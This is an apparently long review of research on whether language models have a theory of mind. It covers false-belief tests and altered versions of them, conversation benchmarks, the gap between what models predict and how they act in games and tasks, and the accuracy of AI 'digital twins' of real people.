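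To show why the answers can differ, Hu and colleagues imagine a program that gets correct products by looking up each pair of numbers in a table, but has not learned to multiply. They also describe a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, which treats an animal as recognising itself if it uses a mirror to find and touch a mark on its forehead. Passing would not show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for animals.

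If developers train a model on each test item it fails, its scores will also rise, even if it reasons no better than before. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend testing open models, because a downloaded copy doesn't change. Ordinary background knowledge can also help a model pass. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because that is where forks usually are.

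A model that fails on a harder story may still be able to reason about beliefs but lack the memory or knowledge of physics that the story also requires. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend controlling for such demands separately and comparing models' scores with people's actual scores on the same items.

Others would accept consistent success as enough. Kosinski leaves open whether language models have a theory of mind, but draws on Alan Turing and Daniel Dennett to argue that a model that solves such tasks could be credited with one. He cites Turing's view that there is no practical difference between having an ability and behaving exactly as if one had it. Pang and colleagues reply that passing isolated tasks is not enough. They follow the practice of animal researchers, who try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, and draw on many kinds of evidence.

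GPT-4 did just as well on the new false-belief stories as on the published ones, so memorised wording cannot be the whole explanation for its results. It may still have memorised the published tests that Strachan and colleagues used, a criticism that Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models*. A simple goal can require complicated means, so Keller and Eisenmann are also right to reject some critics' argument that language models must be relying on memorised patterns because their training only rewards them for predicting the next word.

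A lookup table can predict as accurately as a system with understanding in every case the table contains, but how a system computes its predictions determines what happens in other cases. Consistent success is therefore stronger evidence of understanding when the test cases differ from the training cases in more than names and objects. Hu and colleagues point to AGENT, a test in which a system can learn from scenes of a figure crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit. It must then predict what the figure will do at a barrier with a hole in it. The figure still prefers the easier route in the new scene.

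## Do the results hold when the stories or situations change?

In a perturbation test, testers change one detail of a task that a system can already solve. Suppose Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. A system that keeps track of what Sam knows should change its answer if the bag is made transparent, because she can then see the popcorn, but not if the bag is made red. Testers need both kinds of change, because a system that always gives the standard answer will pass with the red bag, and one that reacts to any unusual detail will pass with the transparent one.

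### The transparent bag

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) gave the transparent-bag story to GPT-3.5, which had done well on the first version of Kosinski's test. The table shows the probabilities GPT-3.5 assigned to "chocolate" and "popcorn" for the original bag and for one made of clear plastic.

| Sentence to complete | Original bag | Transparent bag |
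|---|---|---|
| She believes that the bag is full of ___ | chocolate 99%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 95%, popcorn 0% |
| She is delighted to have found the bag. She loves eating ___ | chocolate 82%, popcorn 14% | chocolate 36%, popcorn 58% |

With the transparent bag, the right word in both sentences is "popcorn". GPT-3.5 completed the first sentence as if Sam didn't know what was in the bag, but it got the second right. Ullman originally reported errors on both sentences. He later found that his prompt contained an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag", which was enough to make "chocolate" the more likely word in the second sentence too.

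His other alterations led to similar mistakes. When Sam couldn't read, GPT-3.5 gave a 98 per cent probability that she believes the bag contains chocolate. It gave 87 per cent when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In a story like the Sally-Anne test, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99 per cent probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, although Mark moved it himself.

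Some altered stories are less clear than others. When Ullman made the cat's containers transparent, he kept the sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which might suggest that John is still mistaken. But the error persisted when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room.

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a program gets a hundred small products right but fails on 213 × 261, we should not credit it with 99 per cent success at multiplication. This argument is strongest when the altered item requires only the ability being tested, and it is debatable whether the transparent-bag story does.

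### Larger sets of altered stories

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) used Ullman's alterations to build a test of 183 questions about 40 stories. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to hints from its owner. GPT-4 scored 97.5 per cent on the original Sally-Anne-type stories, but zero when the containers were transparent or when the object was on a container instead of in it.

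Guessing between two places would give about 50 per cent, so GPT-4's score of zero suggests that it kept giving the answer to the original story. Some of the errors may also have been replies such as "both". The older davinci-002 did better on these altered stories, scoring 66.7 per cent for transparent containers and 71.4 per cent for "on". Progress on the standard story had apparently made the newer model more likely to give the same answer when the story changed.

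Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. People seldom write stories in which everyone can see the truth, so such stories are rare in training text. Training models to be helpful may also lead them to treat every detail in a prompt as important, including a label the character can't read.

*Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) uses a program called ExploreToM to construct stories that challenge a model. The program searches for these stories with A\*, a method that follows the most promising options first. Because the program selects for difficulty, a low score on its stories does not measure how often a model would fail on ordinary ones. The paper attributes models' difficulties partly to poor tracking of what has changed in a story.

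Training on the generated stories raised models' scores on other well-known benchmarks by up to 29 percentage points, but the models may not have gained a general understanding of belief. Ullman had declined to publish a generator of his own because he worried that a model could learn from enough examples to cover all the variations without learning the principle behind them.

### Misjudging the belief or the glass

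To work out that Sam knows about the popcorn, a model has to infer that the bag's contents are visible, that she looks at them when she reads the label, and that she recognises them. A mistake at any of these steps leads the model to answer "chocolate", even if it would reason correctly about her belief given those three facts.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested the steps separately in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. In one of their 14 stories, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model must say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers spelled out a different step in each version and ran every story 20 times.

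| Version of the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining that the container was transparent made no difference, so GPT-4 probably didn't fail because it misunderstood the word "transparent". Adding that Anna recognised the contents helped most. It helped more than an almost identically worded addition saying that she recognised what the label says, so not just any extra sentence would have worked as well. Even with the most helpful addition, GPT-3.5 reached only 54 per cent.

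GPT-4 could evidently reason from what Anna knows, but did not infer what she knows from what she sees. Pi and colleagues consider that inference arguably a crucial part of theory of mind, so in their view the test did expose a weakness, though a narrower one than Ullman's results suggested. The most helpful sentence also leaves little to infer about Anna's belief, because it establishes that she recognises the ice cream.

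Ullman assumed that the alterations would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. But when Strachan and colleagues tried them on 757 people, the participants failed half of them. According to Pi and colleagues, people also did relatively badly with the transparent container. Adults know that others can see through glass, so they may have skimmed the text or expected the familiar plot. Strachan and colleagues could not determine whether people and models failed because they followed a familiar script or because they overlooked the physical details.

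If people with a normal theory of mind fail an item, a model's failure on the same item is weak evidence that the model lacks one. That failure can still be good evidence that the model's predictions will be unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

### Where reasoning step by step helps

Models often do better when a prompt tells them to reason step by step before answering. In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also makes them more robust to changes in the stories. They wrote seven basic stories and altered each in up to ten ways, taking five of the alterations from Ullman. They used 16 versions of each story, as in Kosinski's test, for a total of 1,088 questions. The table shows the average accuracy of six open models from 2023 and 2024 on the false-belief questions.

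| Alteration | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| A known liar describes the contents | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| The story includes irrelevant details | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| The question is about another character | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| The container is transparent | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| The character filled or labelled the container | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| The character relies on past experience | 50.8% | 51.9% |
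| The character can't understand the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| The object is "on" the container, not "in" it | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| The object changes by itself, as when green mangoes turn red | 55.7% | 43.6% |
| The character infers the contents from someone's preferences | 37.6% | 25.5% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most with the unaltered stories and the liar. It seemed to hurt when understanding a later fact depended on one from early in the story, such as that Charlie can't read. Nickel and colleagues suggest that such early facts have less influence as the reasoning goes on. Their format may also have contributed. The models had to state the character's belief after every sentence, which could encourage them to change it when they shouldn't.

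The evidence that reasoning helps with the liar is fairly good, since all six models improved. The evidence that reasoning does harm is weaker, because no model answered more than 14 false-belief questions for any one alteration, and the drop for labels that the character can't understand is less than one question per model.

To find where the reasoning went wrong, the researchers also recorded by hand what the character could reasonably believe after each sentence. In one story, Esther shakes a gift box and can tell that it holds something small, such as chocolate truffles or licorice. The card is from her parents, who are sure she will like the present. The correct entry stays "unknown" until the reader learns that Esther had told them truffles are the only sweets she likes. It then changes to "truffles", although the box actually contains licorice.

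Models that tracked these beliefs correctly were more likely to answer correctly, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.58. Nickel and colleagues conclude that the models mostly follow their written reasoning and fail because that reasoning is flawed. But they counted a chain of reasoning as correct only if it ended with the right belief, which is usually also the answer to the question. Some correlation would appear even if the earlier steps had no influence on the answer. In one model, Mixtral, step-by-step prompting improved the answers even when the reasoning was wrong.

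### Steadier answers or a new ability?

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, even when they aren't told to. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations and gave them to Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. A model earned full marks for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and half marks if it came close or corrected itself when questioned.

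Claude scored lower with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it earned full marks on 10 of the 14 questions, but with reasoning off, it earned 7 points on those ten. It earned nothing on the other four in either mode. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it reversed its answer and explained that he had just put the toys there.

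De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability was already present and that reasoning makes models use it more reliably. They draw on earlier research in which reasoning training mostly helped models find solutions that the underlying model could already reach some of the time. However, the question "Why?" may have served as a hint to Claude that its answer was wrong. Claude with its reasoning off has also still had reasoning training, and outsiders can't use the version from before that training.

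The researchers propose a better test, in which a reasoning model and the model it was built from each answer every question many times. If the original model solves every question the reasoning model solves at least once, the training probably made the model's answers more consistent rather than adding an ability. For questions with only two possible answers, testers would also need to check the reasoning, since a model that guesses will soon get the right answer by luck.

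Benchmark scores that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from another team complicate the picture. On reworded Sally-Anne-type stories, OpenAI's o3-mini scored as follows at three settings for how long it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

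With more reasoning, the model increasingly answered as if the character were mistaken, whether or not they were. The false-belief questions alone would make this look like near-perfect theory of mind. Not every model followed this trend. With more effort, o1's true-belief score rose from 37 to 49 per cent, though this was still far below its false-belief score of 97 per cent.

Claude scored zero on four questions, all about objects in transparent containers or on top of containers, in stories where someone moves the object while the main character is away. No other model solved these questions, though GPT-5 got half marks on those with transparent containers. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these changes are trivial only for someone who can picture the scene.

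All four reasoning models did well on the stories modelled on Ullman's transparent bag, so a general difficulty with transparency cannot fully explain the failures. In one of the failed stories, a flower is moved from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. Claude's reasoning described this as a "classic false belief task" and did not account for the returning character seeing the flower. This error looks more like following a familiar script than a difficulty with transparency.

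### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

A test can avoid the problem of glass and labels by making what people know depend only on what they have heard. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 256 conversations with about 10,000 questions. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and the others talk about Linda's golden retriever while Kailey is away. When Kailey comes back, she doesn't know the dog's breed, but the model has been given the whole conversation, including the breed.

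Kim and colleagues chose conversations partly because stories often contain hints about what people know. A narrator might mention that Carlos didn't see someone move the apple, whereas people in conversation rarely point out such things. The researchers also used wrong answers that share many words with the conversation, to catch models that answer by matching words.

For each piece of information that someone missed, FANToM includes six types of question:

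- What does Kailey believe about the dog's breed, in the model's own words?
- Which of two statements describes her belief?
- Who could correctly answer a question about the breed?
- Could this particular person answer it (yes or no, for each speaker)?
- Who knows that the dog is a golden retriever?
- Does this particular person know it (yes or no, for each speaker)?

All six question types depend on who was present when Linda described the dog. If a model answers that Kailey doesn't know the breed but includes her among the people who do, it is not consistently tracking what she knows. FANToM's strictest score therefore gives credit only if a model answers all six types correctly for the same piece of information. A second score, "All", leaves out the first type so that models can be compared with people, who did not answer it.

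Scores of this kind are much lower than ordinary accuracy. *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nickel, Schrewe and Flek, 2024), an earlier study with the same 1,088 questions, found that four open models answered 58 to 74 per cent of questions correctly, but got all 16 questions about a story right for at most 4.4 per cent of stories. Even a model with 95 per cent accuracy would do this for only 44 per cent of stories if its errors were independent, so a low score can reflect occasional errors as well as a basic failure to understand.

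Reasoning alone does not guarantee consistent answers. In the scores that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, o1-preview got every question right for 44.4 per cent of FANToM's sets, compared with 11.1 per cent for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, did so for no more than 1.9 per cent at any setting.

The best model in 2023, GPT-4, had an "All" score of 12.3 per cent. A rerun in June 2026 used 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets, chosen to preserve its mix of difficulty and conversation length. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60 per cent. Humans scored 87.5 per cent in 2023. The rerun used a language model to grade answers, while the original used fixed rules, so the change in grading may explain some of the improvement.

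The human score comes from graduate students who answered only 32 sets, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 72 and 95 per cent. The students also didn't have to answer the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant for people, so they had fewer chances to make mistakes than the models did. The models probably still do worse than people, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

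In the rerun, the models did better when choosing between two descriptions of a belief than when listing everyone who knew something. They made two kinds of error that did not involve seeing through glass. In one conversation, before Nathaniel arrives, Josue describes volunteering in Ecuador, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly assumed that Nathaniel knew about it. GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite mistake, leaving people out of the list unless they had explicitly shown that they knew.

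Other errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in later, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there. A model answered that he believes she does know, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. The benchmark counted this answer as wrong, although it is arguably the better account of what Collin believes.

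## Do language models act on what they infer about others?

Suppose a language model plays rock-paper-scissors against a program that always plays rock. After a few rounds, the model predicts rock whenever someone asks what the program will do next, but it then plays scissors, which loses to rock.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own actions to that agent. They argue that most benchmarks, including stories like Sally-Anne, measure only the literal kind. We rarely test people for both, because we assume that someone who expects an opponent to play rock will play paper. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the mismatch between prediction and action in language models a knowing-doing gap.

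Riemer and colleagues define the literal error over T rounds as

L = D( φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T) ),

where a₁ to a_T are the partner's actions and â₁ to â_T are the predicted ones. The function φ can leave the actions as they are or translate them into goals or beliefs, and D measures the distance between the two results. In the experiments, this is just the percentage of wrong predictions. The functional measure is regret,

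Δ = Σ_t (r*_t − r_t),

where r_t is the model's reward in round t and r*_t is what the best possible policy would have earned against the same partner. No prediction appears in this formula. To connect the two measures, the researchers also calculate the regret of an imaginary player that always makes the best reply to the model's predictions.

### Predicting rock and playing scissors

The models played 100 rounds against a partner that never changed its move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player who chose at random would have a regret of about 1 per round.

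| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama 2 70B predicted nearly every move its opponent made but played little better than at random. Game theory can justify random play because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept that this makes sense against an expert, but point out that language models mostly deal with people and programs that do not play perfectly. Random play forgoes almost all the available reward against an opponent that has played rock 50 times in a row.

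The DeepSeek model, which was trained in reasoning, showed the opposite pattern. It played slightly better than the learning program, but more than a third of its predictions were wrong. It did not do as well against rock-paper-scissors partners that reacted to its moves, where its regret was 0.906.

Mixtral also played the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. It predicted more than 97 per cent of its partners' moves in both games. But its regret was nearly ten times what it would have been if it had acted on those predictions.

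The predictions depended heavily on how the researchers obtained them. In rock-paper-scissors, Mixtral's predictions were right 96.7 per cent of the time when the researchers read them from the probabilities it assigned to the next word, 59.6 per cent when it answered a question, and 33.5 per cent, about chance, when it reasoned step by step first. It is hard to say which method shows what Mixtral "expects".

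### Is it a planning fault?

A language model that predicts its opponent will play rock, then plays scissors, which loses to rock, may be good at predicting its opponent but bad at planning. If a system has a separate predictor and planner, engineers can test each part. A language model has no such division, but an experimenter can give it the correct prediction and see whether its choices improve.

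When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to play, the model's regret in rock-paper-scissors fell from 0.444 to 0.238. That was still far above the 0.083 of the learning program, which never saw the payoffs. Adding an instruction to maximize reward lowered the model's regret to 0.153, and removing the payoff table from the prompt lowered it to 0.103. The researchers suspect that the model has trouble reasoning over long prompts. Whatever the cause, the model had been told its opponent's next move, so the problem here was in how it chose its own.

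It does less to defend the benchmarks. Developers might use a benchmark score to decide whether a model is ready to act on its own, and a planning fault matters as much to that decision as a false prediction. Riemer and colleagues grant that literal theory of mind could be enough for a system that only informs a human decision-maker. They also grant that further training would easily fix the problem in games this simple, but most companies do not retrain a model for each user.

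The reply also depends on the assumption that a stated prediction is the model's only expectation about its partner. A policy can also contain an implicit expectation, and a policy with no particular expectation would produce near-random play. Looking inside the network doesn't answer the question by itself, because a network can represent another agent's intention without acting on it.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

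*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) requires no planning, so poor planning cannot explain a model's failures on it. It uses 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models and checked by people. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould, will she pay for the crisps or report them, and, if she paid, was that reasonable? Guessing would score 50 per cent on each question.

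| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether the act was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o nearly always answered that the person did not know, but in half the stories it then predicted that the person would act as if they did. Such a prediction about Mary is wrong even when the model has correctly identified what she knows. The scores on reasonableness are lower than guessing would produce, and most of the models seem to have judged Mary by what the reader knows. The wording of the question may partly explain this, since paying for mouldy crisps is "reasonable" given what Mary knew but not given the mould. The question about what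 she will do does not have this ambiguity.

The scores on what the person knows probably overstate the models' ability. The main character is unaware in every story, so the right answer is always "no", and the study has no true-belief control to detect models that simply prefer that answer. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the study, scored 91.8 per cent on this question but did worse than chance on what the person would do. The larger Llama 3.2 3B scored only 62.1 per cent on what the person knows.

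Gu and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. Putting the model's own answer about Mary's knowledge into the prompt worked best. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy to 96.9 per cent on behaviour and 84.1 per cent on reasonableness. GPT-4o reached 82.8 per cent on behaviour but only 42.2 per cent on reasonableness. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference.

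Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting behaviour to 62.8 per cent but left Llama 3.1 405B's almost unchanged. Longer reasoning helps only if it covers what the character believes. In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the snake threatened the neighbour's safety and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning did not address how the neighbour could know about the snake.

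### One theory of minds or several?

If a language model's answers about knowledge and behaviour can contradict each other, they may not come from a single understanding of how minds work. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly. It defines theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. Such a model should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically, work equally well in different settings, and give predictions that fit its explanations.

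In the first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt states what is in them, what Jason believes is in them and which fruit he likes, and GPT-4o predicts which container he will open. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box contains nothing but fruit he dislikes. Across all 243 combinations, GPT-4o's predictions matched a formal model that used beliefs, desires and the effort of walking more closely than they matched versions that left any of these out.

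The second setting replaces the containers with two films, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the fruit with two genres, action and romance. Every situation with fruit has an exact counterpart with films, yet GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. When it had to infer mental states from Jason's actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires.

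The researchers then checked GPT-4o's explanations against its predictions. Suppose it sees Jason walk to the basket and infers that he likes apples and thinks the box is full of them. Given that belief and that desire, it ought to predict the box, so the explanation fails by the model's own lights. A stricter check uses Bayes' rule,

P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) P(m),

to calculate how probable GPT-4o should consider a mental state m, given an action a and the other mental states n, if its inferences followed from its predictions. GPT-4o fell short on both checks in both settings.

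This is compatible with high benchmark scores, because a benchmark usually marks each answer separately. A model can learn one way of predicting where people look and another of explaining why they looked there, and lose no marks when the two conflict. Some tests are also easy to score well on. In the fruit setting, a model that always answered "box" would agree with the full formal model 85 per cent of the time.

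Muchovej and colleagues tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning first. The two settings may also be less alike than they seem. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps, so even someone with a perfectly unified theory might be less sure that Jason would wait. But this difference cannot explain contradictions within one setting.

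### From mental states to behaviour

Researchers can also locate where a model fails by giving it the correct mental states and asking only what follows from them. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) did this with real conversations from counselling, emotional support and charity fundraising. GPT-5 was right 93 to 95 per cent of the time when it read a passage and chose what a speaker believed, wanted or felt. When it saw only a description of those mental states and had to choose how the conversation continued, it was right 15 to 17 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, scoring 80 to 87 per cent on this second task.

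Yadav and colleagues call this forecasting task functional theory of mind, but the model is still predicting other people rather than choosing its own actions. In Riemer and colleagues' terms, the task is a harder test of literal theory of mind.

The task may also be unfair in places. GPT-4o wrote the wrong options to resemble the right one, and the human checkers disagreed so often that only 54.3 per cent of the items were kept. When the wrong options came from unrelated conversations instead, GPT-5 scored 62 to 95 per cent. Its below-chance score on the hard version suggests that it tended to prefer the wrong options, perhaps because an invented continuation can fit a description more neatly than what a real person said. The task is still possible, since a professional counsellor answered all 20 sample items correctly. A second expert and Gemini 3 Pro each got 16.

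In *Mental World Modeling*, Fei and Zhao (2026) tried to strengthen the link between inference and action by making it explicit. Their procedure, MENTIS, has a language model write down the physical situation and what everyone believes, wants and feels. The model then works out what one character can perceive, predicts how each of six possible actions would change the scene and people's minds, and scores the results. The task is to pick the character's most likely next action in each of 448 scenes.

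| Method | Average F1 of eight models |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.6 |
| Most common of six reasoned answers | 77.9 |
| Full procedure | 87.9 |
| Full procedure without mental states | 75.8 |
| Full procedure without physical states | 71.4 |
| Humans | 98.5 |

More than half of the improvement over direct answers came from ordinary reasoning and repeated attempts. The full procedure added another 10 points, but it also took many more steps. The 12-point drop when Fei and Zhao removed explicit mental states is better evidence that those states help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the procedure also helped more in interpersonal scenes (26.4 points) than in scenes about objects (14.0 points).

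Fei and Zhao then replaced parts of GPT-5.6 Sol's work with human-checked answers. Correcting its predictions of how each action would change the situation raised its score from 90.7 to 94.2, the largest gain from any single correction. Correcting its description of the current situation raised the score to 93.5.

### Ask, tell or pass

The tests since rock-paper-scissors have all asked about other people's behaviour, but *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) makes the model a player. Its teammate, B, sees an apple go into a bag and leaves the room. Someone then moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. B will have to say what is in the bag, and a correct answer scores the team a point. Before B answers, the model can tell B something or ask another player something, either of which loses half a point, or it can pass and lose nothing. Because B missed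 the swap, the model should tell B about the ball. If B had stayed to watch, the model should pass.

When models had to act without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. Some newer models, also without reasoning, did as well as the ten human participants at judging what others knew. But none did notably better than chance at recognising when they themselves didn't know something, for example when the model's character had left the room and the objects might have been moved since. When they could reason first, the best models were nearly perfect on every task.

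Ackerman ran two more experiments to find out why models failed without reasoning. In one, the prompt listed what each player knew or believed. In the other, the model read the ordinary scenes but answered questions about them instead of acting.

| What the model has to recognise | Ordinary game | Knowledge listed | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the answer itself | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
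| Whether its teammate knows | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% (false beliefs only) |
| Whether the other player is a teammate or an opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% | not tested |

The models chose correctly once they had the list, so bad planning cannot explain most of their failures to judge a teammate's belief. They could also work out a false belief, since they stated it correctly almost every time when asked. Apparently they often failed to work it out when nobody asked. Another possibility is that the models represented their teammates inaccurately, by assuming that anyone who has left the room is mistaken. A model that assumed this would do well on the questions about the content of a belief, because those covered only false beliefs. It would still waste points in the game, where a common error was to tell a teammate something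 he already correctly believed.

The reply that the fault lies in planning is more convincing when the models deal with opponents. Even with the list, the models chose wrongly almost a quarter of the time, and without reasoning they tended to help whoever had to answer, including the other team.

### Arranging what others believe

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can create particular beliefs in other agents. To make Sally think that her marble is in the basket when it is in the box, the model can send her out of the room and then move the marble. Harder goals involve beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs at once. GPT-5 achieved about 80 per cent of its goals and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. However, changes of setting, such as from a hotel to a military base, affected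 people less. Both models and people were better at producing true beliefs than false ones.

For every goal, the researchers also generated a story in which the goal had already been achieved, and asked the model about each belief involved. When false beliefs were involved, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of achieving the goal were about an eighth of its odds of answering all the questions correctly. At that ratio, a model that answered all the questions correctly for 90 per cent of the goals would achieve slightly more than half of them. GPT-5 showed no clear difference between answering and acting.

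The same model predicted people's behaviour correctly in only 64.4 per cent of the SimpleToM stories. One difference is that Slater and colleagues tell the model which beliefs matter, whereas nothing in the story about Mary draws attention to her ignorance. GPT-5 may be good at using beliefs it is told are relevant but less reliable at noticing relevant beliefs on its own.

The gap between knowing and doing is larger on longer tasks. On the hard tasks in *EnactToM* (2026), where agents in a simulated environment must decide whom to inform and work through partners with limited abilities, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3 per cent of belief questions correctly but completed only 6.7 per cent of the tasks. Some of this gap would appear even if the agent understood its partners perfectly, because one mistake can ruin a long task. A fair comparison needs equally long tasks that involve no other agents.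 *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) has a suitable design, pairing an agent's decisions in simulated worlds with questions about plain facts, such as which way it is facing and what it is holding. If agents ignore those facts as often as they ignore others' beliefs, the knowing-doing gap is a general weakness in decision-making rather than a specific difficulty with reasoning about others.

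## How accurately do AI systems predict real people?

In most of the tests so far, a storyteller or a program determined the right answer. When a system predicts real people, the right answer is whatever they said or did, and nobody knows in advance how much of that was predictable. Companies already sell such predictions. A digital twin is a language model that receives data on one person and is meant to answer new questions as that person would. Market researchers, for example, could question twins instead of customers. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that Simile, a start-up in this business, raised $100 million in February 2026.

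### Averages and individuals

Suppose 600 people out of 1,000 support a policy. A model that attributes support to 600 of them at random gets the average right but is right about only 52 per cent of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that attributes support to everyone is right about 60 per cent of individuals, although its average is badly wrong. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that randomly shuffling digital twins' answers among the people they represent would leave the overall distribution unchanged but destroy all information about individuals.

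A pollster may need only the average. An assistant that accepts invitations on someone's behalf has to predict that one person.

### What should a score be compared with?

Researchers often score a twin's answer by its distance from the person's answer:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale.

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. High scores are easy to get on this measure. If everyone's true answer is 4, a program that picks numbers at random will score 0.71 on average.

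A prediction score needs baselines for comparison. Random answers show what score guessing would get. The population average, or a language model given no information about the person, shows how accurate predictions can be from general knowledge of people. A model given only demographic facts, such as age, sex and education, shows whether further data about the person improve the predictions.

There is also a practical limit on accuracy, because people don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice. Researchers repeat the questions, often two weeks later, and divide the twin's accuracy by the people's own consistency to get normalised accuracy. Toubia and colleagues used this method with Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. Wang and colleagues report that the twins were 71.7 per cent accurate on questions withheld from them, about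 88 per cent of the retest benchmark, which implies that the people were about 82 per cent consistent.

Normalising raises the score of a bad predictor too. If random answers were 63 per cent accurate on the same questions, their normalised accuracy would be 77 per cent. A score of 88 per cent is therefore much less impressive than it would be if random answers scored zero.

Park and colleagues built AI twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. Kinzinger and Hartmann report the twins' normalised accuracy, on a scale where 1 matches people's own consistency. On questions from the General Social Survey, it was 0.83 with the interviews alone and 0.86 with survey answers added. Demographics alone gave 0.74, so the best twins closed slightly less than half of the gap between 0.74 and 1. In economic games, normalised accuracy was lower, at 0.66.

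### Twins facing new questions

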